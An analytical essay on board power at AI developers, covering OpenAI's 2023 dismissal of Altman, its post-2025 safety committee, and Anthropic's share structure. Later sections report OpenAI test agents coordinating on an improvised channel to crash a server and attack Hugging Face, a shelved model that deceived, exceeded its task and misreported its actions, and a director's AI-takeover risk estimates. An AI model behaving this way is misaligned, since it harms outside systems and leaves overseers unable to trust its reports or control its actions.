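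A director who resigns before a release can still warn people who might stop it, while one who leaves months afterwards mostly protects their own reputation. But a director who expects to win over one more colleague should usually stay for the vote. Leaving makes most sense for someone who has lost the argument, has no realistic chance of gaining allies, and knows something that outsiders could use. If the director has nothing specific to tell outsiders, resigning will most likely just let the majority fill the seat with someone more agreeable.

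## OpenAI in 2023: the directors who removed the chief executive and lost their seats

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors agreed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Because they had a majority, none of them had to resign in protest or settle for an objection in the minutes. Within a week Altman was chief executive again and three of the four were leaving the board. Most of the people involved have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, and no other dispute between directors and management at an AI company is as well documented.

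### The six directors and their ties

Shortly after the dismissal, The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as consisting of three co-founders and three independent directors.

| Director | Position and ties | Voted to dismiss Altman | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive | No | Chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
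| Greg Brockman | Co-founder, president, chair of the board | No | President again |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder, chief scientist, large shareholder | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Yes | Kept the seat |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University | Yes | Left the board |

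The independent directors had ties of their own. The blogger Loeber, who reconstructed the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages, thought D'Angelo should have resigned when Quora began developing Poe, a chat service that partly relied on OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that got most of its funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Toner had worked. Open Philanthropy's founder, Holden Karnofsky, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, when he left because his wife was helping to start Anthropic.

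Loeber argued that these links made Toner's and McCauley's votes too predictable to count as independent. Both were concerned about AI risk, but one would expect that of people chosen to put safety first, and Loeber cites no money that either stood to make from the vote. D'Angelo, who had a more ordinary conflict of interest, was the only one of the three to keep his seat.

### Who could remove whom

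The directors were the only members of OpenAI's nonprofit. The bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave the members the exclusive right to elect directors, set the size of the board and remove a director with or without cause. Directors stood for election every year. The board could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, without giving a reason. The bylaws capped the board at seven, but it later grew to nine, so OpenAI must have amended at least one clause.

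Under these rules, any four of the six directors could remove either of the other two, so Toner could be removed in the same way as Altman.

The majority could also act without warning. A special board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act in writing only if every director consented. But when the same six people acted as members of the nonprofit, a majority could act by signing a document, without a meeting or notice. Four of them could remove the other two from the board this way and then, as the whole board, dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. This route fits The Verge's (2026) report that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document on 16 November 2023, the day before they told Altman.

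### Objections that worked

Earlier in 2023, the independent directors had twice stopped Altman without a formal vote. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes excerpts from Toner's deposition that describe both occasions.

In April, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. This surprised Toner, because the directors had discussed conflicts at length and agreed to object only to close involvement with a company training its own advanced language models, which Quora was not doing. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Toner then persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him, and the matter went no further. She concluded that Altman and Brockman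 were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise the company more actively.

On the other occasion, Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. These are Toner's recollections, and she was in a bitter dispute with Altman by the time she gave them. If they are accurate, private objections changed outcomes at OpenAI, and no director lost a seat for making them.

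However, directors could not get a new member appointed by objecting. Three directors had left between January and July 2023, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. The candidates they discussed included the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano. Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. His recommendations included Bret Taylor, who became chair after the settlement. McCauley recalled that when D'Angelo interviewed Taylor, Taylor himself raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict.

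### What the directors thought Altman had kept from them

The complaints about candour varied in seriousness. The best known is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, Altman's answer is that the company regarded the launch as a minor research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed a broader release plan with the board. Employees who bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week guessed 100,000 at most. The omission would be misconduct only if the board had asked to hear about such launches, and there is no public evidence that it had. Toner was not surprised, and she testified that she was used to the board not being very informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

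The complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, concerned Altman's ownership of it. D'Angelo heard questions about the fund's structure at a dinner and emailed the board, and the directors then learned that Altman owned the fund. This mattered because Altman sat on the board as an independent director, which the board defined as someone with no financial interest in OpenAI, even if that person was the chief executive. OpenAI later said that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and that he had no financial interest in it. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the directors should have been told about his ownership directly.

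The complaints about safety procedures were more serious. Under questioning, McCauley agreed that these matters contributed to the dismissal:

- Altman told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and this was not accurate.
- A test of GPT-4 went out in India without a review by the joint safety board, and Altman did not tell the directors.
- Altman said the legal department had told him that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review, and this was also untrue.

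In the excerpts, McCauley answers "yes" to a lawyer's descriptions, which is weaker evidence than an account in her own words. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave some support for the third item. She testified that Altman and the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, had given her different accounts of whether the model needed a review, and that she made sure it had one.

Much of this reached the independent directors through a 52-page memo by Sutskever. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* of October 2025, D'Angelo was probably the one who asked for it. Sutskever wrote that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Most or all of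 the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever did not check the claim about the safety review with Kwon, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, he did not know. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

### Toner's paper and the effort to remove her

In October 2023, CSET published a paper Toner had co-written about costly signals, which are statements or actions that carry a penalty for the sender if they fail to follow through. The paper was mainly about how governments can judge one another's intentions on AI, but one of its three case studies covered companies releasing language models. In a passage quoted in *Who is Helen Toner the Australian woman ousted from the board*, the paper credited Anthropic with holding back Claude to avoid feeding the hype about AI, until ChatGPT's release made the delay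 pointless.

Altman complained by email that Toner's paper was damaging criticism from a board member. Toner defended it as academic analysis. Sutskever, who would vote with her a month later, testified that he found the paper a strange thing for her to write and close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also said that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave. Toner had therefore lost a colleague's sympathy over a few pages of public comparison, shortly before she needed his vote, which supports the view that directors persuade more easily in private.

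The New York Times reported that Altman then phoned other directors and told them that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. A 2024 evaluation of Toner's interview found the evidence equivocal because only Toner had made the accusation under her own name. McCauley has since supported it under oath, in the deposition that Heath excerpted. Altman has said that he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection.

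Toner dates this episode to late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman, so the paper did not start the dispute. The phone calls did give the directors another reason to distrust him.

### Counting the votes

Removing Toner would have taken four votes. Altman could probably count on Brockman, who had backed him over D'Angelo, and perhaps on Sutskever. With both, he would have needed one more vote, from D'Angelo or McCauley. A director who believed that McCauley wanted Toner gone would have concluded that Altman already had enough votes. In Warther's model, directors stay silent because they have to guess what their colleagues think. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman to tell them what their colleagues thought, until they compared what they had heard.

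The table shows how different changes to the board would have affected a vote to dismiss Altman, assuming Altman and Brockman always vote against dismissal, the independent directors vote together, and any newcomer votes with the side named.

| Board | Votes needed | Independents with Sutskever | Independents without Sutskever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual six | 4 | 4, passes | 3, fails |
| Toner removed, seat left empty | 3 of 5 | 3, passes | 2, fails |
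| Toner replaced by an ally of Altman | 4 | 3, fails | 2, fails |
| One safety expert added | 4 of 7 | 5, passes | 4, passes |
| One ally of Altman added | 4 of 7 | 4, passes | 3, fails |
| Two allies of Altman added | 5 of 8 | 4, fails | 3, fails |

Removing Toner would have protected Altman once the board gave her seat to one of his supporters. Until then, the other three critics would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors. Appointing a safety expert mattered most to the independent directors, because it would have let them dismiss the chief executive without any founder's support. Altman may have had ordinary business reasons to prefer candidates with commercial experience. But each side could see that the next appointments might decide whether he kept his job, which helps explain the deadlock.

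Loeber thought Altman's dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left in 2023 had stayed. One more vote for Altman would not have changed the result, though two would have. An extra director might still have asked for more time or warned him.

The four directors may also have moved so quickly because they had no votes to spare and one of them had recently been willing to see another removed.

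### From dismissal to settlement

On Friday 17 November, the four directors dismissed Altman and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They gave no details, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. They also removed Brockman, the board's chair, from the board without having told him about the meeting. He resigned from the company. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

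By Monday afternoon, Bloomberg Law reported, almost 95 percent of the staff had threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was ready to hire them. Sutskever changed sides. On 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman.

The new board consisted of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Altman did not get a seat until March 2024, when three other new directors also joined. Taylor and Summers have said that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve. So in return for their consent, the departing directors seem to have got a board that at first did not include Altman, a seat for D'Angelo, who had joined them in removing Altman, and the WilmerHale review.

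### Where the legal power ran out

Nobody could have voted Toner and McCauley off the board. Once Altman and Brockman were gone, the nonprofit's board had four members, and removing one of them would have taken three votes. Sutskever had changed his mind, but he had only one vote. The other three could have stayed in office and refused to rehire Altman. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reported that Musk's lawyer played a podcast clip at the trial in which Altman appeared to concede that the board had the legal power to fire him but that this had not quite worked in practice.

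The directors had no leverage over the people and money that OpenAI depended on. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied the computing power that ran OpenAI's models, and it could withhold that power. Microsoft also made the employees' threat to leave believable. Employees who left would ordinarily have risked their OpenAI shares, but as Microsoft discussed hiring them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was calculating what it would cost to pay them for those shares. In messages that became evidence in the lawsuit, Lightcap put the figure at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's stake, and the nonprofit board had nothing comparable to offer employees who stayed.

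The directors also lost the support of the two executives who had supplied their evidence. They made Murati interim chief executive, and she joined the employees demanding Altman's return, according to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024). Sutskever testified that he withdrew his support for the dismissal because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His shares were then worth about $4 billion, although he said he had not been worried about losing them. The other three directors, who were supposed to have no financial interest in the company, held out longer. Advocates of directors without a stake would predict this result, but it is a single case, and Sutskever also worked beside the people who were threatening to leave.

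Murati wanted Altman back even though she had provided much of the directors' evidence against him. She later testified that he was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her support for his return complicates a popular explanation that the directors lost because they never explained themselves. Altman testified that they gave him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming (Quartz, 2026), and employees knew no more than that. A fuller account might have won some employees over, but others could have believed that Altman misled people and still wanted him back because they thought the company would collapse without him.

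The directors could answer the threat of collapse by appealing to OpenAI's mission, but this answer was very unpopular. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her position is defensible for a nonprofit that exists to make AI benefit humanity, and Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be right. But it was unlikely to win the board any support from people whose jobs and savings were at stake. According to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she regarded as intimidation.

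### Why Adam D'Angelo kept his seat

D'Angelo, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all voted to remove Altman, but only D'Angelo was on the new board. The reason has to be inferred, but it can't be that Altman considered him harmless. Toner says Altman had tried to remove D'Angelo seven months earlier, and D'Angelo probably asked for the memo that preceded Altman's dismissal.

D'Angelo's background is a more plausible reason. He ran a technology company and had been chief technology officer of Facebook. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back* contrasted the academics and researchers on the old board with the business and technology experience of the new directors. Investors and executives who wanted a more conventional board could accept him more easily than a policy researcher. He also had not criticised OpenAI publicly, whereas Toner had done so in her paper.

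The departing directors, whose consent was necessary for a lawful settlement, had their own reason to want D'Angelo on the new board. He knew the evidence and could make sure that the board examined it. Sutskever could not easily have filled that role because he had reversed his position on the removal and still worked for Altman. These explanations are compatible, and D'Angelo may have kept his seat because he was the only one of the four whom both sides could tolerate.

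D'Angelo's case shows that voting to dismiss a chief executive does not always cost a director the seat. It is weaker evidence on whether a dissenter can stay and remain effective. D'Angelo was one of four directors who voted to remove Altman, then one of three on a board that had just agreed to work with Altman, and by March 2024 one of seven. That month the board expressed full confidence in Altman, and Taylor called the conclusion unanimous. If that included D'Angelo, he had either changed his mind or decided that the question was closed.

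### A dispute about safety, honesty or method

Many people at first saw the dismissal as an attempt to slow OpenAI down. The Economist guessed that the directors objected to OpenAI pursuing new products with too little concern for safety. WilmerHale's review, which the new board published only in summary, rejected that explanation and attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman. According to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), Taylor told reporters that the dismissal was "simply a breakdown in trust" but that the old board had acted in good faith.

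In their testimony, the directors mostly agree that the dispute was about honesty. Fortune (2026) reported that Toner told the court there was no single cause but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight. None of the four has described voting to stop a particular model.

Yet the directors probably dismissed Altman over honesty because they needed honest information to do their job on safety. Of the incidents McCauley confirmed, three involved safety reviews and a fourth was the failure to appoint a safety expert. A board that does not believe what it hears about safety reviews cannot judge whether a model is safe, even if every model released so far has been harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said that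 none was required, a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley said the directors' doubts about their oversight were growing while they expected the stakes for safety to get much higher.

The summary of the review does not say whether the directors were right that Altman had not been candid, which is the most important question. OpenAI reported WilmerHale's finding that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons, which means the directors did believe this. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read the summary as finding that the board should not have fired him. But the summary says only that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that does not oblige it to. Toner and McCauley responded that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight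 should be unacceptable", in a joint statement that Techlife News printed in *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

The trial also did not settle whether the directors had good reason to remove Altman. In cross-examination, Musk's lawyer reminded Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", The Mendocino Voice reported. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. But those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so the court did not have to rule on the directors' decision.

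There is more agreement that the directors handled the dismissal badly, whatever their reasons. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and did not warn important stakeholders or let Altman respond. They expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Within three days of the dismissal, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) presented it as a lesson for other boards.

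The directors could have avoided some of these mistakes by checking the memo's claims with Kwon, preparing a fuller public explanation before they acted, and making sure Murati would stand by them before they put her in charge. Other precautions would have been risky. An inquiry in which Altman could answer the charges would have given him weeks to find a fourth vote against Toner, and a warning to Microsoft might have reached him within hours. With one more reliable vote, the directors could have taken a slower and more open approach, but they had spent months failing to agree on whom to appoint.

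## OpenAI's safety committee since the 2025 restructuring

Four OpenAI directors used the board's strongest power when they dismissed Altman in 2023, and three of them lost their seats. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board now has the narrower power to hold back a single model, so a director who distrusts a model's test results can ask it for a delay without putting the chief executive's job in question.

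The board created the committee in May 2024, initially to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself. In September 2024, the board set out the committee's authority in a document that OpenAI had not published two years later. By the October 2025 restructuring, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee.

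### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed the restructuring in court. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Both agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same commitments. Several of them directly affect a director who wants to stop a release.

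The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so OpenAI Group's investors have no vote on who sits on it. The Foundation and the Group had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security, and to send California a copy. The contract is not public, and OpenAI has not explained what it counts as safety and security, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee must approve only releases or also large training runs or risky internal tests.

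The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. It may act on its own judgment, for instance because a model scored just below a threshold soon after a run of security incidents. Without this power, an executive could answer a worried director by showing that the model had passed.

The Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, so an executive can't properly argue that a delay would lose the company customers. The executive can still argue that revenue pays for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, because both arguments concern the mission. The rule helps a dissenter in the debate, but a majority that wants to release a model can usually find permissible reasons.

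The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who is not a Group director. Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. He has no right under this provision to see information that executives keep from the Group's board, so the provision would not have solved the problem that the 2023 directors complained of.

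The Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and access to models that it reasonably needs, which partly fills that gap. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, but Kolter would need a majority of that board to support him.

California's agreement also requires senior Group executives to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. It does not provide for meetings with the safety committee, whose members would know most about a disputed release. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release. If so, the committee's members have some legal reason to object, which most American directors lack.

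### Who can remove whom

| Position | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group director | The Foundation's board alone | The Foundation's board, or two thirds of the Group's shareholders | Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Foundation director | Fellow directors, under the 2016 bylaws | Fellow directors, with or without cause, under the same bylaws | The 2025 agreements add none |
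| Chair of the safety committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | Presumably the same board | The successor must be a Foundation director outside the Group's board |

California's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint Group directors, but only "the power" to remove them. The difference is deliberate, because the Group's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors, though investors would find this hard in practice. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares after the restructuring. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation defends a director, removal would take about 90 percent of the other holders' votes to reach the required two thirds of the total. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that a funding round in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to 22.3 percent, which would lower the share needed from the other holders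 to about 86 percent. If they did remove a director, the Foundation would choose the successor.

Investors cannot remove a Foundation director, but the other directors may be able to. Neither agreement specifies who can remove a director. If the bylaws that governed the 2023 dispute still apply on this point, a majority of the directors can remove one without giving a reason. The Foundation had eleven directors after Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, so six votes would be enough.

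Kolter's position as chair is no more secure. California's memorandum names him as chair when the restructuring takes effect, and Delaware's commitments say only that he will hold the post "initially". Until September 2026, he was the only director eligible to be chair because all the others sat on the Group's board, so replacing him meant recruiting a new director or persuading a colleague to give up a Group seat. Christiano is now eligible too, which makes replacing Kolter easier in principle, although a majority that wanted a less outspoken committee would be unlikely to choose him.

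A board majority could also outnumber the dissenters on the committee without removing them. The agreements do not fix the committee's size, and they bar only its chair from being a Group director. Suppose three members of a five-person committee want to halt a release. If the board adds two members who favour the release, the three become a minority on a committee of seven.

The Foundation must tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but replacing the chair or adding members would not obviously count as one. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a vaguer term that might cover both. Notice would not give an attorney general a vote, but it would give them time to ask questions, which might make the board hesitate.

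### Two boards with nearly the same members

Before Christiano arrived, the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Nearly everyone who votes on whether to dismiss the Group's directors is therefore voting on themselves and their colleagues. The agreements require these directors to take annual training on their separate duties. The Group's chief compliance officer helps provide this training, which covers when directors should not put the Group first.

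Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market:

- Sam Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI.
- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large customer.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
- David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, two financial companies that buy OpenAI's products.

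Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but its own board decides whether a tie could compromise a director's judgment. Commercial ties don't always predict how a director will vote, though. D'Angelo had the same tie in 2023 and voted to dismiss Altman.

The agreements gave OpenAI a year, until late October 2026, to have a second Foundation director who did not sit on the Group's board. Ten months in, it had appointed two new directors, each to both boards. Then, on 9 September, the Foundation appointed Christiano and announced that he would be only a non-voting observer on the Group's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the Foundation's own statement is better evidence.

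Christiano's appointment met Delaware's requirement about seven weeks early. California's wording is less clear. It calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) besides the committee's chair. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of the directors serving then should have left the Group's board. If it means anyone serving when the year ends, he counts. The second reading fits the apparent purpose better, since both states wanted a second director with no duty to the company's shareholders.

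Kolter and Christiano have two of the eleven votes on the Foundation's full board. To pass anything there against the company's wishes, they would need votes from four colleagues who also sit on the Group's board. They have a better chance on the committee, which is smaller and has its own powers.

### What the committee is known to have done

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Kolter described two cases in which the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. Similarly, directors in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study asked for more information far more often than they voted against a proposal.

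Kolter's testimony shows that the committee has changed model release dates, but not that it has overruled management. He said that nobody pushed back, so executives either accepted the committee's requests or had no strong objection to them. As far as outsiders know, he did not have to hold the committee's position against a chief executive who insisted on a launch date. OpenAI has not published which models were delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter was describing his own committee's work, but he was under oath, and his testimony is more than is public about any other board committee at an AI developer.

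The committee normally becomes involved late in decisions about safeguards for a new model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. By September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it to mention that the committee belongs to a separate nonprofit or that it can stop a release. Employees who rely on the framework would underestimate the authority that the attorneys general negotiated for the committee.

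The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises harder questions, because much of what went wrong happened long before any release. According to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws mainly on OpenAI's own disclosures, the sequence ran as follows:

1. AI agents began to exchange messages on an improvised board on 12 May.
2. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
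3. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July.
4. About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

There was no release for the committee to block. Its mandate also covers safety practices in model development, but its members could have used that authority in June or early July only if they knew about the tests. It is still unknown whether they did. OpenAI responded publicly that the committee would oversee the investigation. In August, the company also announced new safeguards, said it would update the framework, and kept some training and testing on hold until it met a stricter security standard.

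The committee may lack staff, since the Foundation has hired people to give away money but, as far as is publicly known, none to oversee the company. At the trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation doesn't do research, but he left out its job of overseeing the company, which the attorneys general insisted it keep.

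The committee has also allowed the release of a contested model. In early September, OpenAI released Astra, which it had judged to have critical capabilities in cyberattack and defence. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards because the framework did not yet specify any for models at that level. InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story reported that the committee has the final say on such releases. It also reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. The members may have examined Astra closely and been satisfied, but there is no public record of a vote, a condition or a dissent.

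### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due out in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back. It did worse than the previous model on one test of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

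This is the clearest recent case of OpenAI giving up a planned release over safety, but there is no public evidence that the committee made the decision. Jain is an employee, and the news reports attribute the decision to the company. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and credited OpenAI for it, but argued that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

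The committee could still have played a part. Its members may have asked for the test results, as Kolter testified they often did, or executives may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse it. The only evidence that Christiano influenced the decision is that he had joined less than three weeks earlier. Safety staff could equally have persuaded management without any director's help. If they did, the decision reflects well on OpenAI's internal process but gives little evidence about whether a director could have forced the same result on unwilling executives.

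OpenAI could settle the question by disclosing when the committee reviewed the model and what it concluded. Earlier in the month, Not For Private Gain had asked for similar disclosures to be included in the annual public report that the Group must publish under the agreements.

### Christiano's warnings in November

Christiano's views were unusually public when he joined the committee. He also advises the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, where he recuses himself from anything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. In his statement on joining, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risks, but his tone was much darker two months later.

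On 10 November 2026, he gave the opening talk of the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series associated with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the most likely cause of death for most people in the room was "an AI accident" (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He called the field's path over the previous three to six months extremely alarming. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he expected the chance of a takeover to be roughly even.

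Six days later, Christiano was more specific, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year was nearer 10 percent than 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In September, he had estimated the risk of losing control of AI within a year at 4 percent. He also doubted that AI companies' risk assessment and governance, which his own committee is supposed to oversee at OpenAI, were mature enough to notice when things were starting to go wrong.

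He then called for AI companies, including OpenAI, to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He reasoned that if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently been inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take at least some months and possibly a year, and he admitted that few people shared his view.

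Christiano was a serving director when he told a large lecture audience that his company's industry might kill them, and he kept his seat. A week later, Constantin described him as sitting on the Foundation's board and its safety committee. There is no public sign that OpenAI rebuked him, asked him to stop or tried to remove him. By contrast, in 2023 Altman complained to Toner about a few critical pages in an academic paper and then, by her account, worked to get her off the board.

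The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. Christiano said on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. He criticised the whole industry, including OpenAI's main rival, whereas Toner's paper had compared that rival favourably with OpenAI. He did not disclose any votes or name any colleague who disagreed with him. The Foundation had also known his opinions when it appointed him, and had publicly cited his willingness to challenge assumptions as a reason for choosing him, so removing him two months later for expressing those opinions would have been embarrassing. Only a few weeks have passed, and companies that want a director to leave usually wait for the term to end.

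Christiano did draw criticism from outside. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, argued that his seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings, and asked why anyone who believed them wouldn't spend every waking hour trying to shut the technology down. Wilkins credits him with "decision-making power", which is only partly true. Christiano has one vote of eleven on the Foundation's board, one on the committee and none on the Group's board. If he resigned, he would lose those votes and his view of the company from inside, and he already has the public's attention without resigning.

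A sharper version of the criticism is that Christiano has called for a pause that his own committee might be able to require. The committee can demand measures to reduce risk, and it oversees security in both the development and release of models. Whether its authority extends to stopping work on algorithms depends on the unpublished contract and the September 2024 document. If it does, Christiano could propose the pause to the committee and ask for a vote. He told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it, but did not say where anyone stood. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether he has made the proposal, or how Kolter and the other members would vote.

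## Anthropic's trust and its founders' voting share

At OpenAI, the Foundation's directors can remove a safety-minded colleague if enough of them agree. At Anthropic, people outside the board, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect and remove most of the directors. The company's seven co-founders control nearly everything else that shareholders vote on.

Anthropic described this arrangement on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. The shares began trading on 19 November.

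### Two shares with most of the power

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, sets out five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holder can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other directors | No |
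| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with the remaining 49.9% | Yes |
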